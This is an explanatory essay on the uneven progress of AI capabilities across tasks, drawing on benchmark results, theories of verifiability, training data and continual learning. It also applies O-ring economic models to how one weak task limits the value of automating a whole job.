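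These results are stronger evidence than most test scores, because nobody can memorise the answer to an open problem. Programming scores are more doubtful. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, models can often name the faulty file from the bug description alone, and they do so far more often for projects in the test than for others. Margondai and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation. The mathematics results have a different limitation. A list of solved problems leaves out failed attempts, so it shows how far AI can reach in mathematics but gives no success rate to compare with other fields.

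AI models have done much less well at choosing which research to do. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test in which models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and pick the one in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50%, so the model closed a little over a third of the gap between chance and human performance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

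A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The August result is at the edge of that range, so it is hard to say that any of these models has the skill, or that the newer ones have lost it. TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal is better. Still, the results show that models able to settle famous conjectures have no large advantage over an ordinary researcher on this task, and probably no advantage at all.

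Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR (2026) found a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be well ahead of Fable 5.1 at work with checkable results, which leaves open how much the model's judgement improved.

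### Business cases and the scoring rule

AI models are better at some kinds of judgement than others. Business schools teach judgement with written cases like the one that misled GPT-4 in the consultants experiment, and current models handle most of these well. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) collected 615 questions from 238 cases. They turned each instructor's solution into a checklist and had an AI model grade the models' answers against it, with human graders checking a sample.

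With partial credit, the average score of three leading models ranged from 80.1% in marketing and sales to 95.0% in business and government relations, so AI's ability looks fairly even across the disciplines. When an answer counts only if it meets every item on the checklist, scores range from 25.8% in operations and service management to 82.5% in decision analysis, and the spread grows from 15 points to 57.

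Which rule is better depends partly on how the answer will be used. A manager can use an answer that covers nine points out of ten as a first draft, but may need all ten to act on it without reading it first. Patel and colleagues consider the strict rule unreasonably harsh for some open-ended questions. The benchmark is built around instructors' model answers, and students might miss many of the same items, so a low score in operations may reflect a longer or fussier checklist.

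A question's discipline is a poor predictor of whether models will fail on it. Discipline accounts for only 3.6% of the variation in scores between questions, while the case a question comes from accounts for about 22%. Nearly half the variation is between questions on the same case. Results reported at the level most benchmarks use therefore miss much of the unevenness, and a good average in finance does little to predict whether a model will get a particular finance question right.

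Patel and colleagues also gave the questions to four OpenAI models spanning about two years. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the average rose from 63.9% to 87.2% with partial credit and from 13.2% to 47.6% under the strict rule. All twelve disciplines with at least fifteen questions gained ten points or more with partial credit. Whether numerical questions improved faster than the rest depends on the scoring:

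| Gain in points, GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4 | Numerical questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 29.0 | 20.8 |
| Every item required | 30.4 | 36.2 |

Changing how answers are scored can reverse a claim that AI is improving faster at one kind of work than another, even when the answers stay the same. To support such a claim, either the gap must be too large for the scoring to explain, or several measures must agree.

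Recent progress on these cases has been slow. With partial credit, GPT-5.4 scored only 2.3 points more than GPT-5. Some slowing is normal near the top of a test, partly because answer keys contain mistakes. Margondai and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 6.5% of the questions on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, so a model that answered every question correctly would lose marks.

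On 615 business questions, Claude Fable 5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much smaller model. It got 88.0% against Sonnet's 88.4% with partial credit, and 50.9% against 49.6% under the strict rule. Both models failed about half the questions under the strict rule, so a lack of room to improve does not fully explain the result. Fable 5 had also set a record on Epoch AI's general index. Patel and colleagues suggest that work on its software engineering did not carry over to business analysis. Some of the remaining checklists may be impossible to complete, but a large improvement overall with almost none on these questions is good evidence that AI improves at different rates on different tasks.

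### Gradual or abrupt gains

AI could improve suddenly on a few tasks at a time or gradually on many tasks at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Thompson and colleagues at MIT call the first pattern crashing waves and the second rising tides.

The steepness of METR's curve helps to tell them apart. If *β* were very large, a model would complete nearly every task shorter than its horizon and almost none that were longer, so each doubling of the horizon would bring a whole band of tasks within its ability. With *β* at 0.6, success rises much more slowly. The horizon has to double 4.6 times to raise success on tasks of a given length from 20% to 80%, which takes about a year and a half if it doubles every four months and more than two and a half years if it doubles every seven. OpenAI's internal figures also look like a tide, since success rose by 23 points on the shorter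 tasks and 22 on the longer ones.

AI's performance on an individual task can still improve abruptly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The average can therefore rise slowly even as AI goes from consistent failure to consistent success on many individual tasks at different times. A manager who depends on one of those tasks may see no progress for a year and then a sudden improvement.

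### When the order changes

Showing that AI's strengths have changed order is harder than showing that they differ in level, because it requires measuring at least two tasks, each at two dates, on comparable scales. One clear case is in the ability profiles by Hendrycks and colleagues, where mathematics overtook general knowledge between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A more recent reversal involves the game-like puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, which were among AI's weakest areas before GPT-6 Astra. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored below 1% on them, while the best agent had completed 2.5% of freelance projects the previous October. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly mastered the puzzles but completes only about 21% of the projects. The two percentages measure different things, so the early gap of about two points means little, but the later gap is too large to dismiss.

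Elsewhere the order has been stable. In METR's 2025 comparison, computer use stayed roughly two years behind the intellectual fields. On the business cases, the disciplines had nearly the same order of difficulty for models from three companies, and that order did not change with Fable 5. Because those models came out within months of one another, the similar results show that developers share the same weak spots at a given time, but they are much weaker evidence that those weak spots will remain in two years.

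## Why some tasks improve faster than others

Models from rival developers have the same weak spots, so uneven progress probably comes from things the developers have in common, such as their training methods and the data available to them.

### Checkable results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and an automatic procedure scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to do whatever scored well.

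This method doesn't need examples of good work, but it needs far more scores than people could supply. Programming suits it because a computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds. For mathematics, developers use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so a model can't earn a reward for an argument that merely looks convincing.

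In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that how easily AI can be trained on a task is proportional to how easily the result can be verified. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. A new diet lacks most of these properties. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but finding out whether it works would take years. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand can make a task easier to check.

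The law fits AI's rapid progress in mathematics and coding and its poor results in choosing between research proposals. Wei also points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But few benchmarks cover hard-to-check tasks, so benchmark results are not enough to conclude that such tasks improve more slowly.

Comparing tasks within one profession avoids some of this difficulty. Beckett (2026) considers production engineering, the work of keeping live software services running. Some of this work has checkable results, such as forecasting how much capacity a service will need, but Beckett argues that the job as a whole does not. OpenAI's figures for its own research fit the law less well. The company's agents completed far more of the monitoring tasks than of the tasks that involved writing serving code, although code is usually easy to test. This may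 be because the coding tasks were harder.

Checkability can't explain why models fail on simple pictures. A short program can draw two lines and calculate how often they cross, so a developer could produce millions of such puzzles with correct answers. Yet the leading models of 2024 struggled with the line-crossing puzzle in Toner's talk. A task that is easy to check is easy to train on, but developers still have to train models on it.

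A check can also be accurate but incomplete. Alperen Keles points out that automatic tests cover only the facts somebody chose to state, and that two people would write different tests for the same system. A test could confirm that the retail analyst's program adds up the sales column correctly, but it would catch the returned goods only if its author knew about them.

### Practice environments

Some results are easy to check but hard to practise for. A customer either signs a contract or doesn't, but a model can't try ten thousand sales pitches on the same customer. Karpathy's *Verifiability* sets three conditions for a practice environment: the model can start again, it can make many attempts efficiently, and an automatic process can reward each attempt. Selling to real customers meets only the third condition.

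*This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) makes a similar argument from robotics, where engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. The startup Figure taught a virtual robot to walk by simulating years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to simulate. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explains that "the floor doesn't do anything", whereas a hammer moves in the hand. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that fails with a real hammer. A company must then pay people to demonstrate the task or let a clumsy robot learn by doing it, and both are slow and expensive.

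Lee illustrates the problem with a 2017 study in which a virtual hand, trained only by trial and error, gripped a hammer awkwardly. The study is weak evidence for a sim-to-real gap, because the awkward grip appeared within the simulation. It does show that trial and error can produce a strange technique.

Go and programming have almost no gap between training and real use. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself, under the same rules as any real match. The rules of a programming language likewise define exactly what a program will do, so skills from training carry over to real projects. Lee argues that almost every office profession is more like hammering, because it involves other people and nobody can simulate them accurately. If so, AI should improve slowly at selling, negotiating and managing, even where the results are easy to measure.

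But language models already converse well, even though nobody has built a realistic simulation of society. They learned much of this skill from written conversations. Toner thinks AI is very good at building a relationship with one person through text, but she expects it to take longer to handle a video call among many people with conflicting interests. Lee's argument therefore seems strongest for work where other people react over weeks or months, because written records capture little of that.

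Better methods may also reduce the need for exact simulation. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system that predicts what will happen around a robot and adjusts its predictions during planning if, for example, an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

### Training data

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns by predicting text, most of it written by people. It therefore gets plenty of practice with subjects people often write about, and very little with things they do without describing them. In Gans's model, a well-documented subject would have many known points close together.

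The amount of available text explains models' weakness in rare languages better than the difficulty of checking translations does. Founder Collective, an investment firm, repeats Wei's example that models are superhuman at competition mathematics but struggle to translate Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and western Canada. The firm attributes the difference to verification, but French translations are also hard to check automatically, and models translate French well.

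Other knowledge is scarce because it belongs to a single workplace. Toner describes a colleague who manages the finances of their research centre at Georgetown University. She has to use several awkward portals and know which guidance documents are out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email or call. Nobody can easily paste this knowledge into a model's prompt, as a programmer can with a codebase. Some knowledge may never have been put into words. Toner's husband, a chemist, once had an adviser with 40 or 50 years of laboratory experience, and she doubts that a model without hands-on experience could give equally good advice over a video call.

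Developers can buy some of the training data they lack. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that progress on benchmarks reflects billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts for questions and example answers. If data is the main limit, AI should improve in a field soon after developers buy data on it. Tasks that require knowledge specific to one employer should improve last, because data on them would be of little use to anyone else.

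The data explanation doesn't account well for tasks where AI has gone beyond what humans have recorded. AlphaZero learned without human games, and no existing text contained the proofs that AI produced for open problems in 2026.

### Memory and learning on the job

Toner's colleague presumably learned the portals by using them. A language model's internal settings normally stop changing when its training ends, so it can carry lessons between jobs only as text, such as notes or a record of earlier work. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI would become general once it could learn continuously, according to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. *Thoughts on AI progress* cites as evidence of this weakness that developers train AI systems in advance to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't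 have to practice every program they might need.

Several benchmarks from 2026 directly measure learning on the job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives AI systems sequences of related tasks in which the early tasks teach something useful for the later ones. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. One detail it can learn is that the database stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables and reformat some columns, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

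To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues also ran each system with no access to its earlier tasks. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 20 out of 100 without experience and 40 with it has achieved 20 of the 80 points it could still gain, so its gain is 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt. The same model gained 18.2% when it relied on a notepad it maintained itself. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong, which would be a serious problem with a database like the retail analyst's. *ContinualSkillBench* also found that working through tasks in sequence generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and field.

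Newer models learn more from practice. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play an obscure board game ten times, taking notes, and are scored on the better of the last two games. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing this score with the score from a run of only two games. In July 2026, the ten-game score was no higher than the two-game score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more of the game's 21 objectives after practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models reached two to three more.

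So the weakness has shrunk within a few months, at least for short periods of practice. One game takes an experienced person two to four hours, so ten games are roughly a week's work. Until September, Epoch AI also ran tests with 18 games, but the extra practice had little effect. These tests don't measure learning over longer periods, such as an employee learning a company's habits over a year.

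Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that AI systems will have to keep learning after training because the world is far more complex than any simulator. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton describes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network trains on new ones, as "totally curable". The two have founded a company to build systems that keep learning, but these are still more an aim than a result.

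Poor memory can't explain why AI fails at tasks where the input contains all the necessary information, such as tracing a rope in a photograph or comparing two written research proposals.

### Developers' choices

In January 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had "screwed up" the quality of GPT-5.2's writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He explained that the company had "limited bandwidth" and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. His explanation is unusually direct evidence that a weakness came from a developer's priorities.

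Karpathy has since widened his own account to include such priorities. Notes by dsebastien on a talk he gave in 2026 record the formula

capability ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Nobody has measured these factors, and the last three overlap because developers presumably focus mostly on whatever has economic value. But if the factors multiply, one very low factor is enough to keep a capability weak. That would explain why models do poorly on the line-crossing puzzle, which is easy to check but which few customers would pay to have solved.

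Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, build a formal model of training under a limited budget. (This is Peng Wei, not the Wei of verifier's law.) Training changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its measured error. Each ability *C*ᵢ also has a direction in which it would improve fastest, written ∇*C*ᵢ. If *g* is the direction of the training step, ability *i* receives the share

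*E*ᵢ = |∇*C*ᵢ · *g*| / Σⱼ |∇*C*ⱼ · *g*|

An ability's share of each training step depends on how closely its direction matches the step's, and falls to zero when the two are at right angles. The shares in each step add up to one, so their sum over all steps, weighted by step size, is a fixed total. Shu and Wei assume that each ability's gain roughly follows its part of this total, and conclude that giving more of it to one ability lowers the gain that the others are guaranteed.

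Training one ability can also improve or weaken another. Shu and Wei measure this effect with a coupling κ, the cosine of the angle between two abilities' directions. If all the directions are equally steep, training that raises coding by ten points also raises mathematics by five when κ between coding and mathematics is 0.5, and lowers writing by two when κ between coding and writing is −0.2.

The trade-off comes partly from how the shares are defined. They always add up to one, so even a step that improved every ability at once would count as dividing a budget. Shu and Wei ran no experiments, but they offer testable predictions. For example, they predict that enlarging a model without broadening its training objective will improve it generally but leave it uneven.

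Developers' priorities can explain almost any pattern after the fact, since one can always say that a strong area got more effort. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure effort separately from results. Self-driving cars suggest that effort alone doesn't guarantee fast progress. Waymo began testing them on public roads more than 15 years ago, as Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out, and people are only now getting used to seeing them.

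### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers but lacked a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The psychologist Steven Pinker later put it more briefly as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard" (quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*).

Moravec's explanation was that people sense and move without noticing the effort because animals have had about a billion years to evolve the parts of the brain involved. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it feels difficult because we are still bad at it. If he was right, machines should master reasoning long before sight and movement. The failures on rope photographs and the poor results of household robots are consistent with that prediction.

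Normal Tech objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Suppose a sample had 100 tasks, with 25 in each of four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. In this sample, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for AI. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those 50 tasks, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox looks like a law.

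The history of AI also fits the evolutionary explanation poorly. Computers became much better at recognising objects around 2012, roughly a decade before they could write a decent essay, although sight is vastly older than writing. The age of a skill doesn't explain why robots learned to walk before they learned to handle objects well, since both skills are very old in animals. Robotics has fewer researchers and less funding than other AI research, according to *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, so part of its lag may come from choices about what to work on.

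### How far skills carry over

These causes would matter less if training on one task greatly improved others. A model that practised only mathematics and coding could then become good at business strategy, and its abilities would become more even without anyone working on the weak ones. Karpathy treats this kind of transfer as the main hope for tasks that are hard to check.

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, tested how much a network learns beyond what its task requires. He trained small networks on a game in which each board has five slots containing weights. The networks had to predict the category of the next board, which depends only on the total weight in slot 1 and what happened on earlier boards. He then fitted simple classifiers to the networks' internal activity to see which slots' totals they could recover. The classifiers recovered the slot 1 total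 97–98% of the time but the other totals only 5–10%, although adding up the weights takes the same skill for every slot.

Tsiokos also took a network that computed all the totals perfectly and trained it on the prediction task. A single update introduced errors. These networks have a few dozen units in each layer, and he leaves open whether large models behave the same way. A language model trains on so many tasks that it may need more general skills.

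The evidence from large models is mixed. In a review of AI progress in 2025, Leech concludes that models improved at some of the things developers explicitly optimised for, such as coding and vision, but not hugely at everything else. He calls this a subjective impression. Consistent with it, a model that had become much better at software recently made almost no progress on business cases.

Unfamiliar games provide the best evidence for stronger transfer. Epoch AI tested models on a board game it chose partly because they were unlikely to have memorised it. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have on average played the game better than the median person in the study. Developers may well train models on other games, so this result is clearer evidence of transfer between games than of transfer from games to office work.

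### Where the explanations disagree

Progress in mathematics and coding can't show which cause of fast improvement matters most, because both are checkable, easy to practise, well documented and valuable to customers. Tasks with only some of these advantages are more informative.

| Task | Reasons to expect fast progress | Reasons to expect slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Counting where lines cross | Easy to check and to generate | Few customers need it; sight is an old skill that people rarely put into words |
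| Writing legal arguments | Plenty of text; valuable to customers | No quick and accurate way to score an argument |
| Selling by phone | Sales are easy to count | Practice on real customers is slow, and simulated ones are unrealistic |
| Running one employer's finances | Much of the work is on a computer | Much of the knowledge is unwritten and takes months to pick up |

A developer could run an inexpensive experiment on the line-crossing puzzles by training a model on millions of generated drawings, then testing it on new drawings and on rope photographs. If the model mastered both, neglect would be the likely cause of the weakness, and the skill would transfer well from drawings to photographs. If it mastered only the drawings, that would also point to neglect, but the skill would transfer poorly. If it still failed on new drawings, the problem would probably lie in how it processes images,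 and neither more checkable tasks nor a larger training budget would be enough to fix it.

The remedy for AI's weakness at the finance job depends on whether the main problem is missing data or memory. If data is missing, AI will stay weak at the job until somebody writes down how that particular office works. If the problem is memory, a model that learns well from experience could learn how the office works as a new employee does, and the same improvement would help in thousands of other offices whose records no developer has seen.

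## How one weak task limits a whole job

If an AI system does nine of a job's ten tasks almost perfectly and the tenth badly, its value depends on how the tasks combine. It may be worth nearly as much as a perfect system, or only half as much.

### Adding, multiplying and taking the minimum

In some jobs the results of the tasks add up. A support agent who answers ten unrelated questions and gets one wrong has still helped nine customers. In other jobs the result depends only on the worst task, just as a production line runs only as fast as its slowest machine. In a third kind of job, the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so a sales report with wrong figures loses much of its value however good the text is.

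Suppose quality runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect), and a system does nine tasks at 0.99 and the tenth at 0.50. The three rules give these outputs:

| Rule | At the start | With the nine good tasks made perfect | With the weak task raised to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding (average of the ten) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Multiplying | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Taking the minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

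If output is the product of the task qualities, perfecting the nine good tasks raises output by about 9.5%, while bringing the weak task up to their level nearly doubles output. The weak task is then a bottleneck, meaning a task or outside condition that limits the output of a whole workflow. If output is instead the sum of the qualities, the same improvement to the weak task raises output by only 5%.

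Tasks are complements when doing one better raises the value of doing the others well. Under the multiplying rule, perfecting the nine good tasks adds 0.04 to output when the weak task is at 0.50 and 0.09 when it is at 0.99. Under the adding rule, perfecting them adds the same amount in both cases.

Output can be low without a bottleneck. Ten tasks at about 0.925 each also multiply to 0.46, and improving any one of them wouldn't help much.

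Of the two ways of scoring the business cases described earlier, partial credit follows the adding rule and the strict rule takes the minimum.

### Kremer's O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer proposed the multiplying rule in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned in the cold. In a milder example from Kremer, clothes with slight imperfections sell at half price.

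He defines a worker's quality at a task, *q*, as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker has done the task. A *q* of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty or someone who always takes 5% off the value. Leaving out capital, a firm with *n* tasks and one worker for each has an expected output of

output = *n* × *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

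where *B* is the output per worker if everyone works perfectly.

Kremer wanted to explain how small differences in skill could produce the enormous differences in income between countries. With ten tasks, workers with a skill level of 0.95 produce 60% of the maximum and workers with a skill level of 0.90 produce 35%, so a 5% drop in skill reduces output by 42%.

In this model, firms whose workers are already good gain most from hiring another good one. By the same reasoning, fixing AI's weak task is worth most to firms that do everything else well. Raising one task from 0.50 to 0.99 adds 0.45 to output if the other nine are at 0.99, but only 0.19 if they are at 0.90.

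Two of Kremer's assumptions matter a great deal for AI. He assumes that mistakes in different tasks are independent, and that quantity cannot substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

### A worker with more time for fewer tasks

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the multiplying rule to a single worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The firm can rent a machine that does any one of these tasks at a fixed quality. The worker then spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

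For example, suppose a worker has one hour for three tasks, the quality of each task equals the share of the hour she spends on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. If she divides the hour equally, each task has a quality of 1/3 and output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.037. The firm then gives one task to a machine that does it at a quality of 0.30, slightly below hers. She now has half an hour for each of the other two, so output rises to 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075, about double.

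Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the general case. A worker with *h* hours and productivity *a* does each of *n* tasks at quality *ah*/*n*. If machines of quality *θ* take over *k* of them, she does the rest at quality *ah*/(*n* − *k*). Comparing the two products shows that output rises when

*θ* > (*ah*/*n*) × [(*n* − *k*)/*n*]^[(*n* − *k*)/*k*]

The first factor is the worker's own quality before automation, and the second is always less than 1. In the three-task example, the threshold is 0.33 × 0.67², or about 0.15, so a machine could be less than half as good as the worker and still be good enough.

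This result depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to the time spent on each task. If quality rose only with the square root of time, a machine 90% as good as the worker would raise output by 35% instead of doubling it. If extra time didn't improve the remaining tasks at all, output would fall by 10%. A free afternoon may well help a lawyer develop a better strategy, but it probably won't help someone approve time sheets more accurately.

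### Adopting machines in bundles

Gans and Goldfarb also find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. In the three-task example, one machine of quality 0.60 raises output from 0.037 to 0.15, and two raise it to 0.36. The second machine adds more because the worker can then spend the whole hour on one task.

Suppose each machine rents for 0.13 units of output. One machine adds only 0.11, but two add 0.32 for a total rent of 0.26, so the firm should rent both or neither. If machines gradually improve while the rent stays the same, the firm rents none until their quality reaches about 0.55, then rents two at once.

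*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason for bundling. People often get better at one task by doing related ones. The retail analyst removes errors from the data every month and learns from this how the database treats returned goods, which she needs to know to check the finished report. If AI took over only the cleaning, she might keep doing some of it to stay familiar with the data, and output would barely change. Automating the remaining related tasks too adds more, because nobody then needs the practice.

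The first machine doubles output in the three-task example but adds little or nothing in the Stanford model. A manager would therefore want to start by automating a task that takes a lot of time but from which the worker learns little.

### Pay and employment

Gans and Goldfarb argue that partial automation can raise a worker's income because it makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. In the three-task example with one machine of quality 0.30, an additional minute of the worker's time adds 35% more output than before automation. A second machine of the same quality raises total output further, to 0.09, but an additional minute then adds 19% less than it did with no machines, so higher output doesn't guarantee higher pay in this model.

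Pay becomes harder to predict once a firm could plausibly automate the whole job. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the worker may be contributing more than ever, but the firm also has a better alternative to employing them.

Employment can fall while pay rises. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then become ten times as productive. If customers still want ten calculators a day, the firm needs only one worker, but if lower prices raise sales more than tenfold, it needs more than ten workers.

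### What exposure scores miss

Many studies of AI and jobs rely on exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In a 2023 paper, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers, and at least 50% for about 19%. They counted a task as directly exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes. They measured where AI could be useful, but many readers took the scores as forecasts of job losses.

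Gans and Goldfarb argue that averaging exposure across tasks overstates job losses when the tasks are complements. If AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, its average exposure is 90%, but a person must still do the tenth, which may have become more valuable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said similarly in May 2026 that after 90% automation "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans replies that there might also be less legal work, for example, and so fewer lawyers.

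Exposure scores can also understate the threat to jobs with few tasks. Suppose a firm spends $10 million to automate one task. It saves the whole wage if no other task in the job needs a person, but it still has to employ someone if 19 others do. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight different things and have much higher exposure scores.

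Some researchers have begun to include such limits in their measures. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses an index that combines AI's technical ability at an activity with the business risk of automating it. If the risk is high enough, it rules out automation however capable the AI is. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the order of the tasks exposed to AI matters as well as their number.

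### Twelve Cochrane reviews

A systematic review gathers and analyses all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works. In medicine, a review usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*. Cochrane, an international organisation, is known for especially rigorous reviews.

In June 2025, Cao and colleagues introduced otto-SR, a system built on language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. They reported that it had reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, a job they equated to about 12 work-years using traditional methods. In separate tests, otto-SR found 96.7% of the eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers, and was almost as good as they were at rejecting ineligible ones. It extracted data from the studies with 93.1% accuracy,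 compared with 79.7% for people.

In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick presents this as a case where AI does nearly all the work but people still have to do a small part. The system couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data, as human reviewers routinely do. Mollick writes that these gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors. That percentage is a poor measure of the work left for people, since obtaining a single missing dataset could take weeks of emails.

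The remainder was much larger than Mollick's account suggests. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the otto-SR preprint, describes an "end-to-end" workflow, but explains that people first upload the list of citations and the AI then screens the studies and extracts the data. Justin Clark of Bond University told Nature that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review" (quoted in Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). Clark said it didn't design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results.

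A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* adds risk-of-bias assessment as a third automated task. It also clarifies that otto-SR reproduced only the primary analysis of each Cochrane review and that two people checked every discrepancy. It omits the figures of two days and 12 work-years, though the team repeated them on a conference poster.

The original comparison therefore seems to set the machine's time on a few tasks against the human time for whole reviews. If screening and extraction took 70% of the labour, for example, automating them completely would save most of the work but still leave people with 3.6 of the 12 work-years.

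The medical findings also involved human reviewers, who verified otto-SR's output before the analyses were updated. Across the 12 reviews, the system found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. The updated analyses made the results of two reviews statistically significant and removed significance from a third.

Whether people still need to screen abstracts depends on the standard the review must meet. Garrison (2026) tested GPT-5 and a specialised program on ranking abstracts by how likely each study was to belong in a Cochrane review. Some eligible studies ranked so low that people would still have to read every abstract to be sure of finding them all. If a team only needs to match typical human reviewers, otto-SR's results suggest that AI can already do the screening.

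Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, told The New Republic that reviewers need to validate an AI tool for the specific review before using it. Cochrane has also planned a study comparing human-only, partly automated and fully automated methods on individual tasks within ongoing reviews, according to slides from the National Academies.

### Ways round a bottleneck

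A firm often doesn't have to wait for AI to improve at a weak task, because it can give the task to a person. In the ten-task example, a person who does the weak task at 0.95 raises output from 0.46 to 0.87.

Human help with a weak task can take very little time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that soldered cables in a motor factory. It failed twice in 324 operations, and each repair took a person about 47 seconds. Helping takes longer when the person first has to work out what the AI did. For example, to find out whether a sales report counts returned goods, someone has to know the database and look at how the AI queried it.

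Firms can also drop the weak task or buy it from a supplier. If AI draws misleading charts, for example, the analyst could send out the report without them. Suppose the charts are the weak task in the ten-task example and leaving them out lowers the report's value by a tenth. Output would then be 0.91 × 0.90 = 0.82, compared with 0.46 with the bad charts.

Another option is to try again, because AI can make many attempts cheaply. Kremer's assumption that quantity can't replace quality holds less well for AI than for chefs. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and failures are independent, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, which a reliable check can then identify. But many tasks lack a reliable check, and AI's failures are often correlated, so a model that misreads the database once may well misread it five times.

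Checks between steps limit the damage from early mistakes. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable, so he didn't waste his time on a spoiled painting.

The multiplying rule can also overstate how often the whole job fails when the tasks tend to fail on the same cases. If ten tasks each succeed on 93% of cases and their failures are independent, all ten succeed on 48% of cases. If they all fail on the same difficult cases, all ten succeed on 93%, and a firm that can recognise the difficult cases could send them to a person.

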